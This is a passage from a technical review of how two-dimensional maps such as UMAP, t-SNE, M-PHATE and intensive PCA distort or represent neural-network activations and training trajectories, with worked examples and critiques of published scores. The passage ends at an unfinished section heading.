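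The map also showed a "spacing fin" that earlier studies had missed, made of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Tokens nearer the edge of the fin have more spaces before them, in one case 665. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, though they have not found how. Their averages of the raw susceptibilities also change with the number of preceding spaces, which supports the idea without relying on the map.

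The fin depends on small differences between heads. It disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, and each later component accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance. To guard against false clusters, the team varied UMAP's neighbourhood size from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any feature that did not appear at every setting.

Three more models with different random starts also developed coloured bands and a fin. In the main model, the fin's tokens broke away from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it, but something similar happened in only one of the other three. The fin is therefore better established than the way it forms. The fin may depend on the model's tokeniser, which often treats each space as a separate token.

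## How faithful is a two-dimensional map?

Three points that are all the same distance apart fit on a sheet of paper as the corners of a triangle. A fourth point at that distance from the other three has to sit above or below the paper. The best flat arrangement of the four is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions.

The distortion of equidistant points on a flat map grows with their number. Let d be the shortest distance between any two of the n points on the map, and D the longest. Discs of diameter d centred on the points do not overlap, so together they cover an area of nπd²/4. They also fit into a region at most D + d across, whose area is at most that of a circle with that diameter, π(D + d)²/4. So D/d is at least √n − 1. If 100 points are equidistant in the data, the longest distance between them on any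 flat map is at least nine times the shortest.

Hidden units can come close to this case, because units with uncorrelated responses are equally far apart after z-scoring. If all 64 units in a layer were uncorrelated, a flat map would have to put some pairs at least seven times as far apart as others, and a viewer could easily mistake the closer pairs for related units.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

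In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that distortion makes t-SNE and UMAP maps counterproductive even for exploring data. For each cell in several data sets, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the gene counts and the 30 nearest on the map. On average, more than 70% of the cells in the two lists combined appeared in only one list, which corresponds to keeping fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to each other, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the rankings in the gene counts.

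In data from mouse embryos, researchers found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was equally far from the others. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group looked equally scattered on the UMAP map. The ratio of the longest to the shortest distance within a group was 4 to 200 times as large on the maps as in the data. The limit of two dimensions explains little of this distortion, because seven points can be placed on a plane with a ratio of only 2, at the corners and centre of a regular hexagon.

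The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about 1,842 dimensions are enough to keep every distance between any 10,000 points to within 20%. Chari and Pachter also cite the lemma as showing that 10,000 cells need at least that many dimensions, which overstates it. Particular data may need far fewer, and points on a flat sheet need only two.

One of their examples shows how a map can mislead a biologist. They used two competing programs to merge two sets of pancreas cells, aiming to mix matching cells from both sets. The programs mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed.

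Their best-known test used a program called Picasso, which arranges cells into any chosen shape while trying to preserve the distances between them. When they arranged cells into the shape of an elephant, it preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. When they predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% with PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of each cell's original neighbours, while the other two kept less than 5%.

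Every method kept fewer than 40% of the neighbours, so Lause and colleagues agree that the maps lose most of the exact neighbourhoods. They argue that the new neighbours are usually cells of the same type that were nearby in the original data. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured maps that separate clusters, but simulated cells with known types gave the same result.

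The elephant therefore shows that a map can score well on one measure and still have a meaningless shape, but not that t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary. The two sides still disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data, while Chari and Pachter would rather start with analyses aimed at a specific question.

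Neither side recommends using two-dimensional maps for further calculations, but several of the training studies do something very similar. Gigante and colleagues calculated the stability of clusters and the spread of hidden units from positions on the map, and *Multiway Multislice PHATE* calculates entropy from a three-dimensional map. These numbers need to be checked against the original activations, just as visual impressions do.

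### Tests of PHATE

PHATE seems to suit gradual development better than t-SNE and UMAP do. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) compared six methods on four data sets, one of which contained 20,300 cells from primate brain tissue grown in the laboratory for up to 120 days. PHATE showed the cells' development as a continuous path, whereas UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into clusters. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports the same contrast for cells from the human forebrain.

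PHATE did less well on data without a continuous path. In the review, its map of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs was harder to interpret than the t-SNE and UMAP maps, which showed clear topics. *cardinalR* (2025) tested the methods on simulated clusters and found that PHATE drew them as curved shapes whatever their original form. A curve on a PHATE map is therefore weak evidence that the data follow a smooth curve.

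Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured how much of this structure the maps keep, using a score that corrects for chance. If a map placed n points at random, each of a point's k nearest neighbours would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of still being among its k nearest on the map. Han's score is

(share of neighbours kept − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. With k = 10 it measures local fidelity. Averaged over neighbourhoods containing 30 to 50% of the data, it measures global fidelity.

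On two large collections of human cells, PHATE scored 0.03 and 0.06 locally, so it kept on average less than one of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Its global scores were much better, at 0.47 and 0.45. For a neighbourhood of half the data, a score of 0.47 means that the map places another cell in the correct half, nearer or farther, about 73% of the time. PCA scored higher globally on both collections, and a variant of t-SNE scored higher locally.

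These scores depend on which distances count as correct. Han used ordinary distances for the cells, while PHATE is designed to preserve distances based on random walks. The choice can matter a great deal. On a rolled-up sheet, where Han measured the true distances along the surface, the global scores of t-SNE and UMAP were more than 0.5 higher than PCA's.

### M-PHATE's scores against chance

Gigante and colleagues tested their map of the digit-reading network by measuring neighbourhood preservation, the share of a point's nearest neighbours that remain its nearest neighbours on the map. They measured this separately for a unit's neighbours among the other 191 units at the same epoch and among its own copies at the other 299 epochs.

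They also ran each method with and without M-PHATE's kernel. Besides diffusion maps and t-SNE, they tried Isomap, which measures distances along the shortest path from neighbour to neighbour. The table also includes the scores a random map would get.

| Method | Same epoch, 10 neighbours | Same epoch, 40 neighbours | Same unit, 10 neighbours | Same unit, 40 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
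| Diffusion map, M-PHATE kernel | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Isomap, M-PHATE kernel | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| t-SNE, M-PHATE kernel | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary diffusion map | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary Isomap | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

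Within an epoch, M-PHATE is clearly the best method, but it still loses most of each unit's neighbours. Han's correction lowers its scores from 0.26 and 0.45 to 0.22 and 0.30. Of the ten units closest to a given unit on the map, about seven are not among its ten closest in the activations. This fits Ismalej and colleagues' finding that M-PHATE made attacked images look displaced even though most had stayed near their originals.

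The clusters of units that respond to the same digit could still be real, since a unit's neighbours on the map may be similar to it even if they are not the most similar units. One could test this as Lause and colleagues tested cell types, by counting how many of a unit's neighbours on the map respond most strongly to the same digit as it does.

Ordinary PHATE scores no better than chance within an epoch, probably because a unit's closest matches in the whole table are its own copies from neighbouring epochs. Ordinary PHATE links each point mainly to its closest matches, so it makes few links between different units. M-PHATE's kernel always includes links between different units as well as links between copies of the same unit.

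Ordinary t-SNE does as well as M-PHATE across epochs without any special links, evidently because a unit's activations change gradually enough for t-SNE to find its neighbouring epochs. M-PHATE's high score in these columns is therefore accurate but not unusual. Its advantage is that it shows units and epochs together.

Gigante and colleagues also compared how fast each unit moves on the map with how fast the validation loss changes. The rank correlation was 0.81 for M-PHATE, 0.25 for ordinary PHATE and −0.04 for ordinary t-SNE. M-PHATE shows the slowing of training much better than the others, but any two quantities that both shrink during training will have a high rank correlation. Calculating the same correlation from the raw activations would show how much of the 0.81 comes from the map.

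### MM-PHATE's scores against chance

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* reports much higher scores for its 20-unit reaching network, but the score expected by chance is also much higher. Each unit has only 19 possible neighbours, so a random map keeps on average 10/19, or 53%, of a unit's ten nearest neighbours.

| Method | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PHATE | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.852 |
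| t-SNE | 0.440 | 0.669 | 0.834 |
| PCA | 0.417 | 0.659 | 0.835 |
| UMAP | 0.291 | 0.546 | 0.806 |
| Chance | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.789 |

After correction for chance, MM-PHATE scores 0.49 with both five and ten neighbours, while t-SNE scores 0.24 with five and 0.30 with ten. UMAP scores about 0.04 in both cases, so its uncorrected score of 0.546 is almost entirely due to chance. Isomap and locally linear embedding, which rebuilds each point from its neighbours, score about as low as UMAP.

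With 15 neighbours the methods are hard to tell apart. When the researchers repeated the comparison without Isomap, which let them use more of the data, MM-PHATE kept its clear lead with five and ten neighbours, but with 15 it scored 0.859, slightly behind t-SNE (0.863) and PCA (0.860). The researchers describe the ranking as unchanged. With 20 or more neighbours, every method scores exactly 1 because the neighbourhood includes every unit.

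All the maps in this comparison are three-dimensional, so a two-dimensional picture of one may preserve less. The methods again differed less when the researchers compared a unit with itself at other moments. With five neighbours, locally linear embedding scored 0.81, MM-PHATE 0.79 and PCA 0.71.

### What the links build in

M-PHATE links each unit to its own copies from other epochs, so a smooth thread in epoch order shows that the unit changed gradually, but not that it developed in any particular way. The review mentions a similar problem in ordinary data analysis, where sample numbers left in the data by mistake can produce long, thin shapes.

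Small groups of units may also be partly an artefact of the method, because the adaptive bandwidth gives even an isolated unit two close neighbours. In a layer of uncorrelated units, chance differences would determine which units became neighbours, and the map could show small groups that mean nothing.

Other features, such as the mixing of layers, do not follow from the kernel's design. The kernel contains no information about digits or about when the task changes, so it does not force units that prefer the same digit to group together, and a sudden rearrangement at a task switch must come from the activations. The smartphone network's change of direction around epoch 7 must also come from the activations. The map may still distort the size and shape of these features.

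### Controls

Shuffling the epochs separately for each unit would be a better control than shuffling whole checkpoints, which would change only the map's labels. Every unit would keep its thread, but a slice would combine one unit from epoch 3 with another from epoch 200. Any grouping or sudden turn that survived could not come from units changing together. One could also shuffle the units within each epoch, so that the links across epochs connected unrelated units. The threads should then break up, and any that stayed smooth would be a product of the method.

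Gigante and colleagues report neither test. Their comparison with ordinary methods comes closest to removing the links, but an ordinary kernel also adds links between different units at different epochs. Removing only the links across epochs would disconnect the epochs, so weakening them in steps to see which features disappear first would be more informative.

Gigante and colleagues used one set of bandwidths for all their maps, so they did not test how much the maps depend on those values. Similar settings can matter a great deal in other methods. When Chari and Pachter changed UMAP's number of neighbours from 17 to 50, some connections in the inferred paths of cell development disappeared and some arrows pointed the wrong way. Wang and colleagues guarded against this in their maps of tokens by varying the neighbourhood size.

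Training the network repeatedly from different random starts would show which features of the map come from the task and which come from one random start. Gigante and colleagues used 20 random seeds in their cluster comparison, but the paper does not specify whether the seeds changed the networks or only the clustering, so the comparison may not include repeated training runs.

The researchers ran more controls for MM-PHATE. In the artificial Hopf data, the four units whose behaviour never changed formed a compact cluster, so the links did not create a false developmental path for them. For the reaching data, the researchers repeated the label-shuffling experiment with ten random shuffles at each level.

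They also mapped two other kinds of recurrent network, and networks of 10 to 50 units. The transitions were smooth at every size, but the links between epochs could produce that smoothness on their own. The differences between architectures are more informative, because the kernel was built the same way each time. A simple recurrent network without special memory units had a more chaotic map and performed worse.

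The most reliable check is to look for the same feature without the map, as the researchers did when they trained linear probes on the reaching network. Other tools compare the map with the full data. *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model* (2025) projects the layout back into the original space, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software for finding where a map stretches distances. Such tools could show whether a gap between two groups of units in a training map also exists in the activations.

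## How does intensive PCA map a network's predictions?

Intensive PCA (InPCA) represents each checkpoint of a network as a point, placed according to the network's predictions. Together, the coordinates reproduce the distances between checkpoints exactly, although some coordinates subtract from a squared distance instead of adding to it. A plot shows only two or three coordinates, so it can distort those distances.

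### Prediction space, ignorance and truth

Suppose a classifier gives one photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives another 0.6 and 0.4. If the network labels each photograph independently, the probability of "cat, cat" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the probabilities of "cat, dog", "dog, cat" and "dog, dog" are 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04.

With N inputs and C classes there are C^N possible lists of labels, and the network gives each list the probability

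P(y₁, …, y_N) = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_N(y_N)

Prediction space is the space of all such assignments, and a network is one point in it. The probabilities for the individual inputs determine all C^N numbers, so there is no need to write them out. Mao and colleagues note that the formula doesn't require the images to be independent of each other. The images are fixed, and the network's prediction for one doesn't depend on the others.

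Two points serve as landmarks. "Ignorance" gives every class a probability of 1/C for every input, where C is the number of classes. "Truth" gives the correct label a probability of 1 for every input. Networks usually start near ignorance, and training moves them towards truth.

### Why ordinary distances saturate

Intensive PCA compares two predictions for one input by multiplying the two probabilities for each class, taking the square root of each product, and adding up the results. This sum, called the overlap, is 1 when the predictions are identical and 0 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. For the predictions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the overlap is √0.45 + √0.05, or about 0.894.

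The squared Hellinger distance is 2(1 − overlap), so it can't exceed 2. Over N inputs, the overlaps for the separate inputs multiply, so two networks with an overlap of 0.894 on every input have a total overlap of 0.894^N, which quickly approaches zero as N grows. The table shows what happens for three pairs of networks in which each network makes the same prediction for every input.

| Pair of predictions | Hellinger, 1 input | Hellinger, 10 inputs | Hellinger, 100 inputs | Bhattacharyya, any number |
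|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.21 | 1.34 | 2.00 | 0.112 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 0.053 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) | 0.59 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.347 |

With 100 inputs, all three Hellinger distances are almost at the maximum, so the networks look equidistant. Equidistant points are the hardest to fit on a map.

The per-sample Bhattacharyya distance avoids this by taking the logarithm of the overlap, which turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N:

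d_B(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

This distance is the average of the distances for each input, so adding more inputs of the same kind leaves it unchanged. When two predictions are very similar, the distance for a single input is about half the squared Hellinger distance, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small.

The Bhattacharyya distance from a network to truth is exactly half the usual cross-entropy loss. Every wrong label has probability zero under truth, so the overlap is the square root of the network's probability for the correct label.

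The distance has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can have a large effect. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds as much to the distance from truth as about 220 images whose correct labels get 0.9.

### The limit of zero copies

Quinn and colleagues derived this distance from an argument in statistical physics. They were mapping the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down. A 2 × 2 grid has 16 possible states and a 4 × 4 grid has 65,536. On a map based on Hellinger distance, the larger model's predictions curled around a sphere, which made them harder to tell apart. The same happened with four independent copies of the small grid.

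If extra copies make the problem worse, fewer copies might cure it. For N copies with overlap z, the squared distance per copy in their units is

8(1 − z^N)/N

With z = 0.894, this is 0.080 for 100 copies, 0.845 for one copy and 0.888 for a tenth of a copy. As N approaches zero it approaches −8 log z, or 0.893. This is eight times the Bhattacharyya distance, and the factor only changes the scale of the map. (The paper prints the last step as a limit for N going to infinity, which should be zero, and has a stray square in its Hellinger formula.)

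The limit is a mathematical device, since nobody can observe a tenth of a magnet. Quinn and colleagues hypothesize that a method that corrects for too many copies of a system will also work for systems that are large to begin with. The justification is simpler for a classifier, because averaging over inputs is enough to stop the distance from growing with N. InPCA takes its name from "intensive", the physics term for quantities that do not grow with the size of a system, such as temperature.

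Quinn and colleagues also show that InPCA includes ordinary PCA as a special case. If a model predicts measurements with normally distributed noise, the intensive distance is the straight-line distance between its predictions in units of the noise, and the two methods give the same map.

### From distances to coordinates

The procedure for m checkpoints is:

1. Calculate the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair, which gives a table D with m rows and m columns.
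2. Centre the table by calculating W = −LDL/2, where L is the identity matrix minus 1/m in every entry.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors U of W, and sort them by size, ignoring their signs.
4. Give checkpoint i the coordinates Xᵢₖ = √|λₖ| Uᵢₖ, and record the sign of each eigenvalue.
5. Draw the first two or three coordinates.

This is classical multidimensional scaling with two differences. It does not square the distances first, because, as *Information geometry for multiparameter models* explains, the entries of D already count as squared distances. It also keeps the negative eigenvalues, which straight-line distances never produce. The squared distance between two points is

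Σₖ sign(λₖ)(Xᵢₖ − Xⱼₖ)²

Coordinates with positive eigenvalues are called "space-like" and add to the squared distance, while those with negative eigenvalues are called "time-like" and subtract from it. Together they form a Minkowski space. The terms come from special relativity, where time enters the distance formula with a minus sign. "Time-like" doesn't refer to training time, so a time-like coordinate need not follow the epochs.

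The coordinates are exact because Wᵢᵢ + Wⱼⱼ − 2Wᵢⱼ equals Dᵢⱼ whenever the diagonal of D is zero. Mao and colleagues prove this for any symmetric table of non-negative distances with zeros on the diagonal. Random distances in such a table would also fit perfectly, so an exact fit is not evidence of structure in the networks. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee applies when there are as many coordinates as models. It is more informative to ask how few coordinates reproduce most of the table.

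InPCA has no neighbour count, bandwidth or number of random-walk steps to choose, and running it twice on the same table gives the same map. But the map does depend on the choice of checkpoints. Mao and colleagues note that including some checkpoints twice moves the centre and changes the axes. Recording a run more densely at the start therefore gives its early stages more influence.

The table also grows quickly with the number of checkpoints. For 151,407 checkpoints, it has about 23 billion entries, or 183 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Mao and colleagues used software that reads such a table from disk in pieces and calculated only the leading eigenvectors.

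### Three predictions for one input

For example, three networks might classify one input into one of two classes. The first is at ignorance and gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the second gives it 0.9, and the third is at truth and gives it 1.

| Prediction | Row of D | Row of W | Space-like coordinate | Time-like coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0.112, 0.347 | 0.096, −0.009, −0.087 | −0.311 | −0.023 |
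| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.112, 0, 0.053 | −0.009, −0.002, 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| (1, 0) | 0.347, 0.053, 0 | −0.087, 0.011, 0.076 | 0.278 | −0.032 |

The non-zero eigenvalues of W are about +0.175 and −0.005. We can check the map using the distance from ignorance to the middle network. These two points differ by 0.343 in the space-like coordinate and 0.078 in the time-like one, and 0.343² − 0.078² = 0.112, which matches the value in D.

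The negative eigenvalue arises because no ordinary triangle has these sides. The entries of D are squared distances, so the sides are their square roots, 0.334, 0.230 and 0.589. The longest side is greater than the sum of the other two, 0.564, which violates the triangle inequality.

Along the space-like axis alone, the short sides would be 0.343 and 0.246, which add up to the full 0.589. Moving the middle point along the time-like axis shortens both to their correct lengths.

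Biased coins are a more extreme case. A coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails share no outcomes, so the distance between them is infinite, yet each is only 0.347 from a fair coin. Quinn and colleagues mapped 2,000 coins with biases between these extremes. The first coordinate followed the coin's bias, and the second, which was time-like, followed the variance of its outcomes.

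### How separate points can have zero distance

If two points differ by 3 in a space-like coordinate and by 3 in a time-like one, their squared distance is 9 − 9 = 0, even though they appear about 4.2 units apart on a plot. Physicists call a separation with zero squared distance light-like.

The visible gap between two points on the plot is also partly arbitrary. A pair that differs by 5 on one axis and 4 on the other has a squared distance of 25 − 16 = 9, the same as a pair that differs by 3 and 0. A transformation called a Lorentz boost can turn one picture into the other without changing any distance in the data, just as rotating an ordinary map preserves its distances.

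Two networks with different predictions always have a positive Bhattacharyya distance, but a small distance can look large when plotted. Mao and colleagues found trained networks within 0.2 of truth that appeared more than 4 units away from it. In the first three coordinates, these networks' squared distance to truth was negative because the plot left out space-like coordinates, which would have added enough to make it positive.

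This magnification helps show small differences between well-trained networks, but a viewer could easily mistake them for large ones. Mao and colleagues colour the points by their actual distance from a landmark, which guards against this.

### Other choices of distance

*Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* (Teoh, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with Σ(p − q) log(p/q) over all outcomes. This method, isKL, makes it easier to see where time-like coordinates come from.

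For two coins with probabilities p and q of heads, the new distance is

(p − q) × (log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)))

This is the product of a difference in probability, a, and a difference in log-odds, b. Any product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)², so half the sum of the probability and the log-odds gives a space-like coordinate, and half their difference gives a time-like one. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a is 0.4 and b is 2.197, so ab = 0.879 = 1.299² − 0.899².

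Two coordinates therefore describe every coin exactly, whereas InPCA appears to need infinitely many. Teoh and colleagues generalize this result to exponential families, a large class of probability models that includes the normal distribution and the Ising model. They prove that such a model with N parameters needs at most N space-like and N time-like coordinates.

In the Ising model, two different states can also be exactly zero distance apart. Below a critical temperature, a magnet with no external field can be magnetised up or down. Both states have the same temperature and field, so the isKL formula gives a distance of zero between them. The map still shows them as separate points because their magnetisations differ. They are equally far apart along a space-like and a time-like coordinate, and these two separations cancel when the distance is calculated.

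The guarantee is less useful for image classifiers. Mao and colleagues calculate that CIFAR-10 could require 900,000 isKL coordinates. The method also takes the logarithm of zero probabilities, which places the true labels infinitely far from the network's predictions and stretches out the end of training.

*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) instead uses InPCA with the Hellinger distance, partly because that distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Each point in that study is a single probability curve estimated by a language model or another algorithm, so no product over thousands of inputs pushes the distances to their maximum. With squared Hellinger distances, InPCA is PCA on the square roots of the probabilities and has no time-like coordinates.

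### Adding new networks to a map

A researcher can add a network to an existing map without recalculating the eigenvectors. This requires its distance to each of the m original checkpoints, which the researcher centres using the original averages:

W_wu = −½(D_wu − average of D_w − average of D_u + overall average)

Here w is the new network, u is an original checkpoint, and every average runs over the original checkpoints. The new network's k-th coordinate is

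X_wk = sign(λₖ) Σᵤ W_wu Uᵤₖ / √|λₖ|

Suppose a fourth network in the worked example predicts (0.7, 0.3). Its distances to the other three are 0.021, 0.034 and 0.178, and the formula puts it at (−0.151, 0.044), between ignorance and the network that predicts (0.9, 0.1). Mao and colleagues print the formula without the sign of λₖ. Omitting the sign would change the time-like coordinate from 0.044 to −0.044 and put the new point on the wrong side of the map.

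The new point's position is exact only if the point lies in the space that the original checkpoints span. A network unlike any of those checkpoints could still appear close to them because the map has no coordinate for the difference. The difference would show up in the network's actual distances in D.

### Progress from ignorance to truth

Comparing two training runs epoch by epoch mixes up their paths with their speeds. Mao and colleagues therefore replace the epoch with progress, a number that goes from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth.

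They start from the shortest path, or geodesic, between the two landmarks. For each input, the square roots of the C probabilities form an arrow of length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The tips of all such arrows lie on a sphere, where the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. A fraction α of the way along the arc, the prediction g satisfies

√g(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) √p₀ + sin(αθ) √p*] / sin θ

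where p₀ is ignorance, p* is truth and θ is the angle between their arrows. The cosine of θ is 1/√C, so θ is 45° for two classes and 71.6° for ten. With ten classes, the correct label has a probability of 0.66 halfway along. On the geodesic, all inputs advance at the same rate, which real networks have no need to do.

A network's progress is the value of α at which the geodesic comes closest to it. The distance for this purpose is the average angle over the inputs:

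d_G = (1/N) Σₙ arccos Σ_c √(pₙ(c) gₙ(c))

In the worked example, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) is 18.4° from truth. It has covered 26.6° of the 45°, so its progress is 0.59.

With more inputs and two classes, a network's progress is the median of its progress on each input, calculated separately, rather than the mean, because it minimises an average of unsquared angles. Progress on an input counts as negative if the network favours the wrong label, and if the median is negative, the network's progress is zero. For example, if the values for three inputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the network's progress is 0.3, and raising the last value to 1 would not change it. A few images that the network learns very early or very late can therefore have little influence on its progress.

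Progress also differs from accuracy. Every point on the geodesic after ignorance classifies all the inputs correctly, even at a progress of 0.01. Mao and colleagues also show that a network that is completely certain of every answer has a progress of 1 as long as its error rate is below 1 − 1/√C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, such a network could misclassify 68% of the images and still have a progress of 1. These cases are extreme, and in their training data progress followed the error rate closely.

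### Distance between whole trajectories

Two runs rarely have checkpoints at exactly the same progress. Mao and colleagues fill the gaps by moving along the geodesic from one checkpoint to the next, which gives each run a prediction P(s) for every level of progress s. The distance between runs u and v is then

d_traj(u, v) = ∫₀¹ d_B(P_u(s), P_v(s)) ds

or the average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress. If the distances at progress 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, joining them with straight lines gives a trajectory distance of 0.1.

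Consider two networks, one of which gives the correct label probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at three successive epochs, while the other reaches 0.9 one epoch sooner. At the second epoch, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the networks' predictions are 0.034 apart. When compared at equal progress, the networks make the same predictions, so that part of training adds nothing to the distance between their trajectories.

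The definition works best if progress rises throughout training. A run whose progress falls passes the same level more than once, possibly with different predictions each time. A run that stops early has no prediction for the highest levels. Mao and colleagues compared only networks that reached zero training error, which limits this last problem, although some of these networks still stopped short of a progress of 1.

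Trajectory distances are calculated from the full predictions rather than from positions on the map, so the distortion in a two- or three-dimensional picture does not affect them.

### What explained stress measures

Explained variance does not work for InPCA because negative eigenvalues reduce the total. In the worked example, the first coordinate would explain 0.175/(0.175 − 0.005), or 103%. Mao and colleagues instead report explained stress, which for the first d of m coordinates is

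1 − √( Σₖ₌d₊₁ᵐ λₖ² / Σₖ₌₁ᵐ λₖ² )

Squaring the eigenvalues makes them all positive. The fraction under the square root is the share of the sum of squared entries in W that the first d coordinates do not reproduce. In the worked example, the explained stress for the first coordinate is 97%.

Explained variance and explained stress differ even when every eigenvalue is positive. The three checkpoints used to introduce PCA had eigenvalues of 9 and 3, so the first component explained 75% of the variance. Its explained stress is 1 − 3/√90, or 68%.

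An explained stress of 76% leaves 0.24², or about 6%, of the sum of squared entries unexplained, not 24%. This makes it a stricter measure than the share of that sum explained, which would be about 94%.

But explained stress gives little weight to small dimensions, even when there are many of them. Suppose one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each. The first coordinate explains only half the variance, but its explained stress is 90% because squaring the eigenvalues makes the small ones contribute very little. A high value therefore shows that a few dimensions are much larger than the rest, but the rest can still add up to a large share of the variance.

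Explained stress also measures how well the map fits the centred table W, not the distances themselves. Mao and colleagues therefore define "explained pairwise distances" as 1 minus the ratio of the total absolute error in the map's distances to the sum of the true distances. This value can be much lower. For predictions on CIFAR-10 test images, three coordinates had an explained stress of 63%, while ten coordinates in a related embedding explained only 56% of the pairwise distances.

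## Do many different networks train along the same low-dimensional manifold?

Mao and colleagues found that image classifiers with very different designs make similar predictions throughout training, and that a few InPCA coordinates reproduce most of the differences between them. The shared path and the low dimensionality need separate evidence, because networks could be scattered across a flat plane without sharing a path, or stay close together and still differ in thousands of directions.

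### Six architectures and 151,407 checkpoints

Mao and colleagues started with 3,120 configurations, 520 for each of six architectures. The architectures were a fully connected network, two convolutional networks (AllCNN and ConvMixer), a small and a large residual network (ResNet), and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and combines them using attention. For each architecture, they varied the optimiser, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random starting weights. They counted each of ten random starts as a separate configuration, so there were about 312 training recipes.

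After exclusions, 2,296 configurations remained, all trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the median test error ranged from 9.6% for the large ResNet to 39.7% for the fully connected network.

| Predictions mapped | Checkpoints | Explained stress, 3 dimensions | Explained stress, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
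| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 792 | 84% | 96% |

These dimension counts are small for a 450,000-dimensional prediction space, and they come from networks trained with different recipes. The scores are lower for test images because the architectures differ more in how they generalise than in how they fit the training data.

The ImageNet result has the highest score in three dimensions but draws on the narrowest set of runs. ImageNet is much larger, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The 792 checkpoints come from only 13 runs: five random starts for each of two ResNets and three for a ViT, with one recipe per architecture. The result shows that the finding is not limited to small images, but it provides little evidence that the finding holds across different training methods.

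All the runs bend away from the geodesic, along which predictions for every image would improve at the same rate. The networks learn to classify some images correctly long before others.

### How close the paths are

Mao and colleagues grouped whole runs by trajectory distance, joining the closest ones first. The groups mostly matched the architectures. Convolutional networks, including the ResNets, formed one broad group, and fully connected networks and ViTs formed another. Within each broad group, runs were about 0.1 apart on average.

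The choice of optimiser and batch size had the second-largest effect. Among convolutional networks, for example, runs trained with Adam were more like each other than like runs trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of updating weights after each small batch of examples. Weight decay made little difference. Data augmentation also made little difference on the training images, but on the test images it split both the fully connected networks and the ViTs into two branches each.

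Bhattacharyya distances behave like squared lengths, so it is fairer to compare their square roots. For a distance of 0.1 and the distance of 1.15 between ignorance and truth for ten classes, this gives a ratio of 0.29 rather than 0.09. The distance between predictions of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) is also about 0.11, so two runs at an average distance of 0.1 can disagree noticeably about many images. Their paths are therefore better described as similar than as identical.

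Random starting weights have a small effect by the same measure. At equal progress, a network was typically about 0.05 from the average prediction of networks that differed only in their starting weights. If the distances behave like squared lengths, two such networks would be about 0.1 apart, roughly twice their distance from the average. The variation between random starts is therefore not negligible compared with the variation between recipes. The grouping hides some of it because the team averaged over the random starts before grouping the networks.

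The large ResNet followed much the same path as the small one but made more progress in the same number of updates. A 50-layer and an 18-layer ResNet showed the same pattern on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues suggest that better training might therefore let small networks match the test error of large ones. They did not test this, and in their data the small ResNet's median test error was 17.6%, almost twice that of the large one.

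### Starting from the wrong labels

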